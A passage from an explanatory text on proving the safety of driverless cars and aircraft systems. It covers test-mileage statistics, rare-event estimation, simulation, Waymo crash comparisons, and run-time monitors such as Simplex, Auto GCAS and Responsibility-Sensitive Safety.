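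*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars are at least as safe, testers would need to drive them about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

A single death during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and testers need 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take even more miles. If its true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, testers need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

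Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. That is still true, but fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A large improvement is also easier to detect than a small one. If a car had a fifth of the human death rate, 580 million miles of driving would have roughly an 87 per cent chance of showing that it was safer than human drivers. A company can now collect that many miles, but only by carrying the public.

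### Earlier results from aviation

Aircraft engineers ran into this difficulty decades earlier, because they want a flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of testing on one machine. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can measure software reliability at this level.

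They also considered using two separately written programs, but this would not reduce the testing needed. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testers could confirm the individual rates fairly quickly. But they would also have to confirm that the failures are independent, and measuring how often the two programs fail together takes as much testing as confirming a very low failure rate for a single program. The failures of Ariane 5's two guidance units, which ran the same software, are an extreme example of failures that were not independent.

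Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and treats all rates as equally plausible, should put the probability of surviving another s hours after t failure-free hours at

t/(t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the system will run for another thousand without one, and about 0.1% confidence that it will run for another million.

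Engineers know something about a machine before they test it, as a co-author of later work at City, University of London, pointed out in December 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list. Kalra and Paddock use only a car's mileage, whereas the City researchers calculate how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.5 or 5 per 100 million miles. After 50 million miles without a death, an engineer who began 90 per cent sure of the lower rate will be about 99 per cent sure, while one who began undecided between the two will be about 90 per cent sure. The second engineer has about eight times as much doubt as the first, so a strong claim still depends on hazard analysis and other work done before the test, whose value is hard to quantify.

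### Estimating events that nobody has seen

A test drive also produces a log of odd events, such as a mattress on the road or a man in a dinosaur costume directing traffic. Engineers can use the log to estimate how much they have not yet seen. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 unusual events, sorted into types, and 120 of them are of a type that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is

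120/10,000 = 1.2 per cent.

To see why, we can take one event out of the log and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. If it doesn't, the event would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. This is true of exactly 120 of the 10,000 events, so the next event should have about a 1.2% chance of being a new type, provided it comes from the same source as the rest.

A fleet that meets 2,000 unusual events a week should then expect 2,000 × 0.012 = 24 that belong to no known type. The weekly number would vary by chance between about 15 and 34. Even if only one in 500 of these new events is dangerous, the fleet will meet two or three dangerous ones a year.

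The estimate assumes that events arrive independently and that their mix stays the same. One storm can add forty flooded streets to the log in an afternoon, which makes the log look more complete than it is. The result also depends on how finely people sort the events. A loose emu adds to the 120 if they file animals by species, but not if they file every animal under "animal".

Moving to another city changes the mix of events. Suppose the company sends a tenth of the fleet somewhere snowy, where 15 per cent of unusual events are new. The company should now expect 200 × 0.15 + 1,800 × 0.012, or about 52 new events a week, more than twice as many as before. It can't estimate the 15 per cent from the old log, so it has to start a separate one for the new city.

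A software release is harder to allow for, because it changes how the car responds to the same streets. School buses were surely familiar to Waymo by August 2025, so a Good-Turing estimate would have counted them as already seen. Its cars began driving past them because the new release handled them badly. A release may also change which events the software flags as unusual. If the software classifies an unusual event as ordinary with high confidence, the event may never be logged unless a person finds it some other way.

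### The long tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2018 that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may stop improving a self-driving car long before it is safe. This is more likely if the surprises come from a long tail of very rare types than if they come from a few fairly common ones.

Two fleets in different cities each meet a surprise once per million miles on average. The first city has 10 types of surprise, each of which turns up every 10 million miles on average. The second has 100,000 types, each averaging once every 100 billion miles. After 30 million miles, both fleets have met about 30 surprises, and their engineers have fixed every type they saw.

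| | Few types | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Types fixed after 30 million miles | 9 or 10 | 30 |
| Fall in the rate of surprises | About 95% | 0.03% |
| Share of logged surprises seen only once | About 5% | Nearly 100% |

The second team has worked just as hard, but its cars are almost as likely as before to meet something they can't handle. A company can tell which situation it is in from the share in the last row, which is the Good-Turing estimate. The estimate works only if the engineers keep counting a type after they have fixed it.

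Koopman's argument is strongest if every type of surprise needs its own fix. But one general response, such as slowing down for anything the car can't identify, may cover thousands of types, and many rare events are harmless.

Some of the difficulty may come from ordinary events rather than strange ones. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for testing driverless vehicles, as saying that about 95 per cent of the situations in which such vehicles crash or disengage are routine for people. The figure is a rough one from an interview, but if it is close to right, engineers who test only with exotic scenes will miss most failures.

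### Searching for likely failures

Engineers can use a simulator to search for failures before they occur on the road. Nobody can run every combination of conditions, so engineers need a program that selects which to test next. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues published such a method, adaptive stress testing. They used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close.

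The search program doesn't fly either aircraft. It controls whatever the simulator normally leaves to chance, such as how the pilots respond and how the other aircraft manoeuvres. At the end of each simulated encounter it receives a score with three parts:

- A large bonus if the aircraft nearly collide, which the aviation industry defines as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
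- A penalty that grows with the distance between them if they don't.
- The logarithm of the probability of each chance event, which penalises unlikely events.

The program learns which events lead to a high score through reinforcement learning. Suppose one near-collision requires a pilot to respond late (a probability of 1 in 50) and the other aircraft to climb unexpectedly (1 in 200). The probability of both is 1 in 10,000, whose natural logarithm gives a score of about −9. Another near-collision requires a set of sensor faults with a probability of one in a billion, which scores about −21. The program will favor the first, and engineers should give it priority too, because it is 100,000 times as likely. The trained opponents that beat Go programs also searched for weaknesses, but their reward did not favor positions that ordinary players would reach.

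Lee and colleagues found near-collisions much more efficiently this way than by running random encounters. The method doesn't need access to the inner workings of the system under test, so an outside examiner could use it on a company's software. They later extended the method to search for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. A car company could similarly run its old and new releases side by side and look for scenes that only the new one gets wrong, which might have revealed the school-bus failure.

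The search's results are only as good as the probabilities people put in. If people greatly underestimate how often responses are late, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, the search will rank the most important failure too low. A search that finds no failures may have stopped too early.

### Generated scenes

Building simulated scenes by hand is slow, which limits how many flooded streets an artist can model. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates driving scenes. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that creates interactive worlds. Waymo's version produces simulated camera images and matching data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can alter a scene by describing the change in words. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant.

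This makes it easy to test events that a fleet might never record, and to repeat a recorded drive with the car acting differently. But someone still has to think to simulate a flood and decide what the car should do in one. The San Antonio flood incident happened two months after the announcement.

Generated scenes of rare events, which matter most, are also the hardest to check because there are fewer real recordings to compare them with. A generator learns how an elephant looks from ordinary video, but few people have recorded elephants with lidar, so the generated lidar data for an elephant is an extrapolation. It could look convincing to an engineer and still differ from what a real sensor would return.

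Engineers can use a set of difficult scenes to find out that the car can fail, but not how often it will. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues described a way to estimate the rate. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves much more often than real drivers do, and gave each resulting crash less weight in the final count. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, and simulated drivers do it once in 100. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If a million simulated encounters produce 50 such crashes, the estimate is 0.05 crashes per million real encounters, or one in 20 million. Feng and colleagues reported that their method measures crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. But if real drivers actually cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, the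 estimate is ten times too low.

### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

Few published tests have checked simulated failures on a real vehicle. In a 2020 test, Daniel Fremont and colleagues generated scenes with a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car, ran them in a simulator, and then repeated a selection on a Californian test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the scenes that were unsafe in the simulator, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3 per cent of the safe ones were also safe there.

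The simulator was useful for choosing which scenes to test on the track, since failures were far more common among scenes it marked as unsafe. It was not good enough to replace the track, because about one in fifteen of the scenes it marked as safe turned out to be dangerous. The experiment was small, with one car and one kind of hazard, and simulators have improved since. The results also provide little evidence about failures that involve other drivers' decisions, which are harder to simulate than a dummy on a rail.

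Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one driver in each crash with its own software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are plausible, particularly for crashes that began with speeding or drink-driving, but nobody can check them by rerunning the real crashes.

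The school-bus recall is evidence that simulation can miss a failure. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper that every major software update goes through "a combination of real-world testing and advanced simulations", so the August release presumably did too.

### Crash rates of driverless and human drivers

Driverless-car companies can point to how rarely their cars crash, whatever situations the cars have not yet met. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced the most recent comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. Over that distance, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone.

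The autonomous vehicles had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of about 1,024. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32 per cent of them go unreported to the police, but does not do this for serious ones. The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers, such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and anyone can download the data.

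The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared the rate of those crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers.

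| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Main measure | Crashes with injuries | Crashes a person would report to the police |
| Reduction on main measure | 82% | 68% |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Authors | The company | An insurers' research institute |

The 68 per cent reduction is based on 64 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200. Teoh and colleagues would have had to misjudge about 136 more crashes to erase the difference, which is very unlikely. Their method is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where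 the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. That fits Waymo's own data, in which injury crashes in San Francisco fell by 90 per cent.

### What the critics say

In Zipper's January 2026 article, Liu said he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study, published six months later, largely resolves that complaint, though its mileage data still come from Waymo, and no other company publishes mileage. Liu also objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo compares them with human drivers on similar streets, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't cover freeways.

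Koopman pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. But crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. Airbags don't depend on whether the Waymo has a passenger, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. This comparison only partly solves the problem, because people in new cars can still drive drunk. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

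A 2024 study, described in Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes*, matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles and found that the automated ones generally had fewer accidents. But their accident rate was 5.25 times that of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times when turning. The study covered older vehicles from several makers. In Waymo's recent data, injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at junctions are down 96 per cent, so the problem with turning, at least, probably doesn't apply to its current cars.

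Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. By January, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this is worse than the rate for American drivers, which is one death per 80 million miles. But two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that extends well below and well above the human rate. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because it counts the whole death against Waymo's miles even when several vehicles were involved, while the national rate spreads each death over everyone's miles. Raifman and Waymo agree that the mileage is too low for a clear conclusion. Koopman thinks about two billion miles would be enough.

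The same shortage of data affects a claim by the group Impact NYC that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. With so few serious crashes on record, classifying a handful of cases differently could change which rate is higher.

Koopman's most important objection is that Waymo adds together the miles of all its software releases, although a new release could be much worse than the last. He wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Suppose a release is in use for ten weeks and the fleet drives four million miles a week. If nobody dies in those 40 million miles, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. By that standard, no company that updates its software often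 could show that its cars are safe.

A full reset seems too strict, because most of the software stays the same and injuries give an earlier warning than deaths. At Waymo's average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release would have about 27 in 40 million miles. If a new release doubled that rate, it would have about 54, and the company would notice well within the ten weeks. A company could restart the mileage count for injuries after each major update and still learn something useful, while using the pooled record for rarer harms.

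### Safe on average with gaps in its knowledge

Driverless cars can have a good safety record on average and still make many mistakes no person would make. They don't get drunk or tired, so they can avoid most of the many crashes those human failings cause. In Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

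The average crash rate can improve while a particular failure remains uncorrected. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus failures, so they added nothing to its crash rate. If such a failure eventually injured one child in every 100 million miles, it would add 0.01 to a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a change far too small to detect. Someone who approved cars on their crash rates alone would never find the failure.

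Refusing to approve a car until it has no gaps is a more harmful mistake. Waymo's cars appear to have prevented more than 800 injury crashes over the miles they have driven so far, and those crashes would have happened if the cars had been held back until engineers had thought of every situation, including floods and school buses. It is reasonable to decide whether the cars may operate based on their average safety and to keep searching for specific failures, which engineers can often fix without giving up the safety benefit.

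Autonomous weapons have no comparable record. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that a weapon which picks out moving targets should first be shown to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances. She added that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, but no army can collect the equivalent of 270 million miles of ordinary driving.

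## Limiting the machine's actions while it runs

Some of a driving program's mistakes will appear only in use, however long engineers test it. A run-time monitor is a separate component that watches the machine and can overrule or stop it. Preventing a few kinds of harm is easier than driving well, so the monitor can be much simpler than the program it watches. Engineers can sometimes prove that a monitor works, which they can rarely do for a large neural network.

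### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this approach "using simplicity to control complexity". He illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program, prevents it from adding or deleting items, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

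A monitor usually can't check whether a manoeuvre is the right one in this way. But it can check whether the machine could still get to safety afterwards. The Simplex architecture, which Sha helped to develop in the 1990s, does this with a complex controller, a simple backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out a common version of the switching logic, which repeats many times a second:

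1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module calculates where the machine would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. It simulates the backup controller taking over from there.
4. If the simulated machine stays within its limits and ends in a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still, the command goes through.
5. Otherwise the machine carries out the backup controller's command.
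6. The complex controller regains control when a release condition is met.

Suppose a delivery vehicle is moving at 5 m/s towards a wall 6.9 metres away. Its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres to stop. The complex controller issues a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The vehicle would then be travelling at 5.1 m/s and need 6.5 metres to stop, but it would be just under 6.4 metres from the wall. The decision module therefore rejects the command and brakes. It would have allowed the vehicle to hold its speed for that tenth of a second, because this would leave 6.4 metres for a stop that takes 6.25.

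The monitor has to step in while the backup controller can still succeed. As Hobbs and colleagues note, a car heading at 100 mph towards a wall two feet away has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely from that state. The monitor will interrupt harmless manoeuvres if engineers define the set of recoverable states too narrowly, and act too late if they define it too broadly.

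If the complex controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may issue the same command again, and the vehicle will jerk between driving and braking. Designers can prevent this by having the backup controller keep control for a fixed time or until a person approves the change. They can also replace the switch with a filter that picks the safe command closest to the requested one. In the example, a filter would reduce the acceleration instead of braking, but filters generally need more computing.

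Boeing's 777 airliner has a similar arrangement. Sha explains that the aircraft's normal control software is sophisticated, while its second controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

The backup controller can be complex if the monitor checks each of its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this method with neural networks that sometimes give unsafe commands. When the backup controller fails to produce a safe new plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove the method is safe and show it preventing collisions in simulated groups of F-16s.

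Such proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine, and a real vehicle's brakes may be weaker than the model's. They also assume that the monitor keeps running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how an operating-system fault can crash the decision module or the backup controller and leave the machine unprotected.

### The aviation standard

Aviation authorities normally want detailed evidence of how a company developed each piece of safety-critical software. A company that uses a neural network often can't supply this. The standards organisation ASTM International offers another route in F3269, first published in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), lets a company put an unproven function in an aircraft if trusted components limit what that function can do.

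*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes these components, based on a draft of the standard's second edition. An input manager checks incoming data. When a safety monitor detects behaviour that crosses a trigger threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function. If the unproven function performs a safety-critical job, all these components must meet the strict requirements that aviation rules set for that job.

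The company must also show that the protection covers every condition in which the aircraft will fly. In each condition, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the company has to develop it or exclude that condition from the aircraft's operating domain. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is to land straight down should probably not fly over a motorway.

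A company that follows the standard can update the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification. This is very useful for learned software, but the monitor protects only against harms that engineers have specified. Waymo's August 2025 release caused cars to pass stopped school buses, without any known collision. A monitor that checked only for collisions would probably have allowed this. To prevent it, engineers would have had to include the bus's stop arm in the monitor's limits and give the monitor a reliable way to detect it.

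### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has the best evidence that overruling a controller can save lives, although the controller is a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may have passed out in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin worked with the Air Force and NASA to develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in late 2014.

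Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path of a recovery. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the F-16 until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, which makes the system easier to verify, and pilots already know the manoeuvre from training.

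In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the engineers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. An unnecessary pull-up can be dangerous, so the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Needless interventions would also make pilots distrust it. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off, which would leave them without its protection.

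To decide which activations count as nuisances, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The resulting rule uses the time left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. If Auto GCAS activates with less than 1.5 seconds left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation is not a nuisance. An F-16 at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. Pilots can also override the system, turn it off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

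Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three single-seat F-22s, for a total of 16 pilots and 15 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's count appears to be several years old, so the true number may be higher. Some of these aircraft might not have crashed without the system, but one diving with an unconscious pilot almost certainly would have. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. The US Navy will install it in its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

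Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor in a car because the ground stays still, surveyors have mapped it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. But the terrain map is built-in knowledge and can be out of date. For example, it won't include a tall mast built after the survey.

### A safe following distance

In traffic, the obstacles move and other people control them. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that a monitor can use to decide when a car is in danger. One of them is a stricter version of the safe-distance formula for traffic rules, because it allows for a car that speeds up before it brakes:

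d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms cover the response time, the third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, which would bring it to 21.5 m/s. It can brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car at 8 m/s² at most. The safe distance is

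20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 21.5²/(2 × 4) − 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

If the gap falls below 43 metres, the monitor makes the car brake. As long as the assumptions hold, the car will not run into the one in front.

Now suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². The third term rises to 77 metres and the safe distance to 62. A monitor set for dry roads will still accept 43 metres, which is 19 metres too short. If the front car brakes as hard as the formula allows, the rear car will hit it at about 39 km/h.

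A wet road would usually weaken the front car's braking too. If its maximum deceleration fell from 8 to 6 m/s², the safe distance would be 54 metres, and the monitor's distance would be only 11 metres too short. But the front car might also stop faster than its brakes allow, for example by hitting a lorry. If it stopped instantly, the last term would be zero and the rear car would need 68 metres even on a dry road.

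If designers used the wet-road setting all the time, other drivers on a busy dry road would keep moving into the 62-metre gap, and the car would have to brake each time. *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes the same difficulty in off-road machines. Worst-case assumptions restrict their performance, yet the grip of the ground can change during the day in ways that sensors do not easily detect. The institute recommends adjusting the safety settings while the machine runs.

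The monitor then depends on an estimate of the grip, which can also be wrong. Comparing predictions with results can reveal such an error. If the car brakes gently and slows less than its software predicted, the estimate is probably too high, and the monitor can require a longer gap before an emergency occurs. Fraunhofer IESE calls a failed prediction a "surprise" and treats it as a sign that earlier assumptions no longer apply. But this method cannot detect the error if the car has not braked since it reached the wet stretch.

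### Detecting unfamiliar input

Monitors like these enforce limits that designers chose in advance. Other monitors check for signs that the machine has encountered something its training did not cover, and designers do not have to describe what that might be.

A monitor can compare the outputs of several networks and sound an alarm when they differ too much. Engineers train the networks on the same data but start each from different random settings. On a familiar road, five networks might all steer between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees to the left, because the training examples largely determine the answer. In a snowstorm, if the training data included none, their answers might range from 8 degrees left to 12 degrees right.

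Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Andrea Stocco tested this in a driving simulator in 2024. They exposed the simulated car to conditions outside its training data and ran deliberately altered versions of its driving network. Groups of networks detected most of the failures several seconds in advance, with no false alarms. Even a fairly small group was enough, so the method could run in real time. However, the task was to stay on a simulated road, which is much simpler than dealing with traffic. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If every recorded driver rolled through stop signs, all five networks will do the same, and their outputs will show no disagreement.

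Another method measures how far each camera image is from the training data. A network converts the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar images getting similar numbers. The monitor compares this list with those from training and sounds an alarm if even the closest is further away than a limit the designers choose. If they set the limit to allow one false alarm in every 10,000 familiar images, a car that checks ten images a second will have 3.6 false alarms an hour. To reduce false alarms, they could require the alarm to last for half a second before it counts, but a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in that time, and consecutive images are so alike that a false alarm may well last that long anyway.

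The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, where designers can make the door sensor very cautious because reopening the door for no reason delays passengers by only a few seconds. A false alarm is more dangerous in a driverless car, since someone may run into it if it stops for no reason on a motorway.

### Familiar scenes with unfamiliar meanings

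Both methods can miss a scene that looks ordinary but has an unusual meaning. In 2023 Amine Elhafsi and colleagues gave the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights. A car's training data contain plenty of lorries and traffic lights, and its detector may correctly recognise both, but the car may then wrongly treat the lights as signals that apply to it. If the scene's embedding mainly reflects appearance, it may be close to those of many ordinary street scenes, and several networks may agree that there are traffic lights ahead.

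False alarms are common too. The first snow of the year changes nearly every part of the image, so a monitor may sound an alarm even though the street is empty and the car could drive on slowly. How different a scene looks is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

Language models and models that process both images and text can help, because their training covers far more than driving. Such a model can infer from a description of the scene that lights on the back of a lorry don't control traffic. But it is slow, and if it takes three seconds to answer, a car moving at 15 m/s will travel 45 metres in that time.

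In 2024, Rohan Sinha and colleagues at Stanford University combined a fast check with a slow one. The fast check uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into an embedding, then compares it with embeddings from normal operation. The embedding for a lorry carrying traffic lights can be far from all of these even if the picture resembles normal ones. A larger model reasons about what to do only if the fast check flags an anomaly, and the machine's planner keeps several safe options open in the meantime. The fast check identified anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned step by step, even when it used a fairly small language model. However, the fast check still needs a description that includes where the lights are.

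Another Stanford team, led by Christopher Agia, also divided the monitoring between a fast and a slow system in 2024, for robots that had learned household-style tasks by imitation. A quick statistical test checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other. A slower vision-language model checks whether the robot is making progress, which could catch a robot that keeps repeating a useless action. The slower model is suited to this kind of failure because a stuck robot can usually wait for an answer. Together the two monitors detected 18 per cent more failures than either one alone.

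Boats often have more time to react than cars. In 2025 Kim Alexander Christensen and colleagues tested vision-language models on 40 harbour scenes for autonomous vessels. One example was a diver-down flag, which covers a tiny part of an ordinary harbour view but means people are under the water. Models that answered within ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. Ten seconds may be fast enough for a boat moving at walking pace, and models have become faster and more capable since then. But 40 scenes are too few to establish a rate of rare misses, and they provide little evidence of how often a model would raise false alarms over months of ordinary sailing.

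These experiments used different machines, tasks and definitions of failure, so their results don't show which method is best. A company would have to compare the methods on its own vehicle.

### What each monitor needs in advance

All of these monitors depend on something that people supplied before release, and each has its own characteristic way of failing.

| Monitor | What it needs in advance | Example of a miss |
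|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Limits, a model of the machine's motion and a backup controller | The machine passes a school bus because nobody included stop arms in the limits. |
| Auto GCAS | A terrain map, the aircraft's performance and a recovery manoeuvre | The map does not include a new mast. |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Response time and limits on braking and acceleration | The road is more slippery than the stored values allow for. |
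| Disagreement between networks | Several trained networks and an alarm threshold | All the networks have learned the same bad habit. |
| Distance from training data | A record of normal scenes, a measure of similarity and a threshold | A diver's flag hardly changes the image. |
| Language or vision model | Broad training and instructions about the machine's task | The model answers too late, or the description leaves out the important detail. |

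The first three methods need exact knowledge about a narrow danger, but a reviewer can check them closely. For example, someone approving a car can measure its braking on a wet track and compare the result with the number in the formula. The other three do not need a list of dangers, but a reviewer can judge them only by testing them on scenes their developers did not use.

A machine can carry both sorts of monitor. A distance formula can prevent a collision with the car in front whether or not anything looks strange, and a language model may detect a meaning that no formula includes. But each additional monitor brings its own false alarms. If five monitors each independently cause one needless stop in 1,000 hours, the vehicle will stop needlessly about once every 200 hours. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance increases a system's cost and complexity and gives it more parts that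 can fail. They advise against using it when a simple controller can do the whole job or when engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. A delivery vehicle that follows a painted line through an empty factory yard may need only a bumper switch that cuts the motor.

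## Fallback manoeuvres and human help

Designers have to decide what a car on a public road does after a monitor overrules its driving software. They have four basic options, and each is dangerous in some situations.

| Response | Where it works well | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A quiet street at walking pace | A level crossing, or the fast lane of a motorway |
| Pull over | A motorway with a wide, empty shoulder | A flooded roadside, or a crash with someone under the car |
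| Carry on slowly | A junction where the signals have lost power | A school bus with its stop arm out |
| Ask a person | A road closure with confusing signs | An emergency that leaves no time for an answer |

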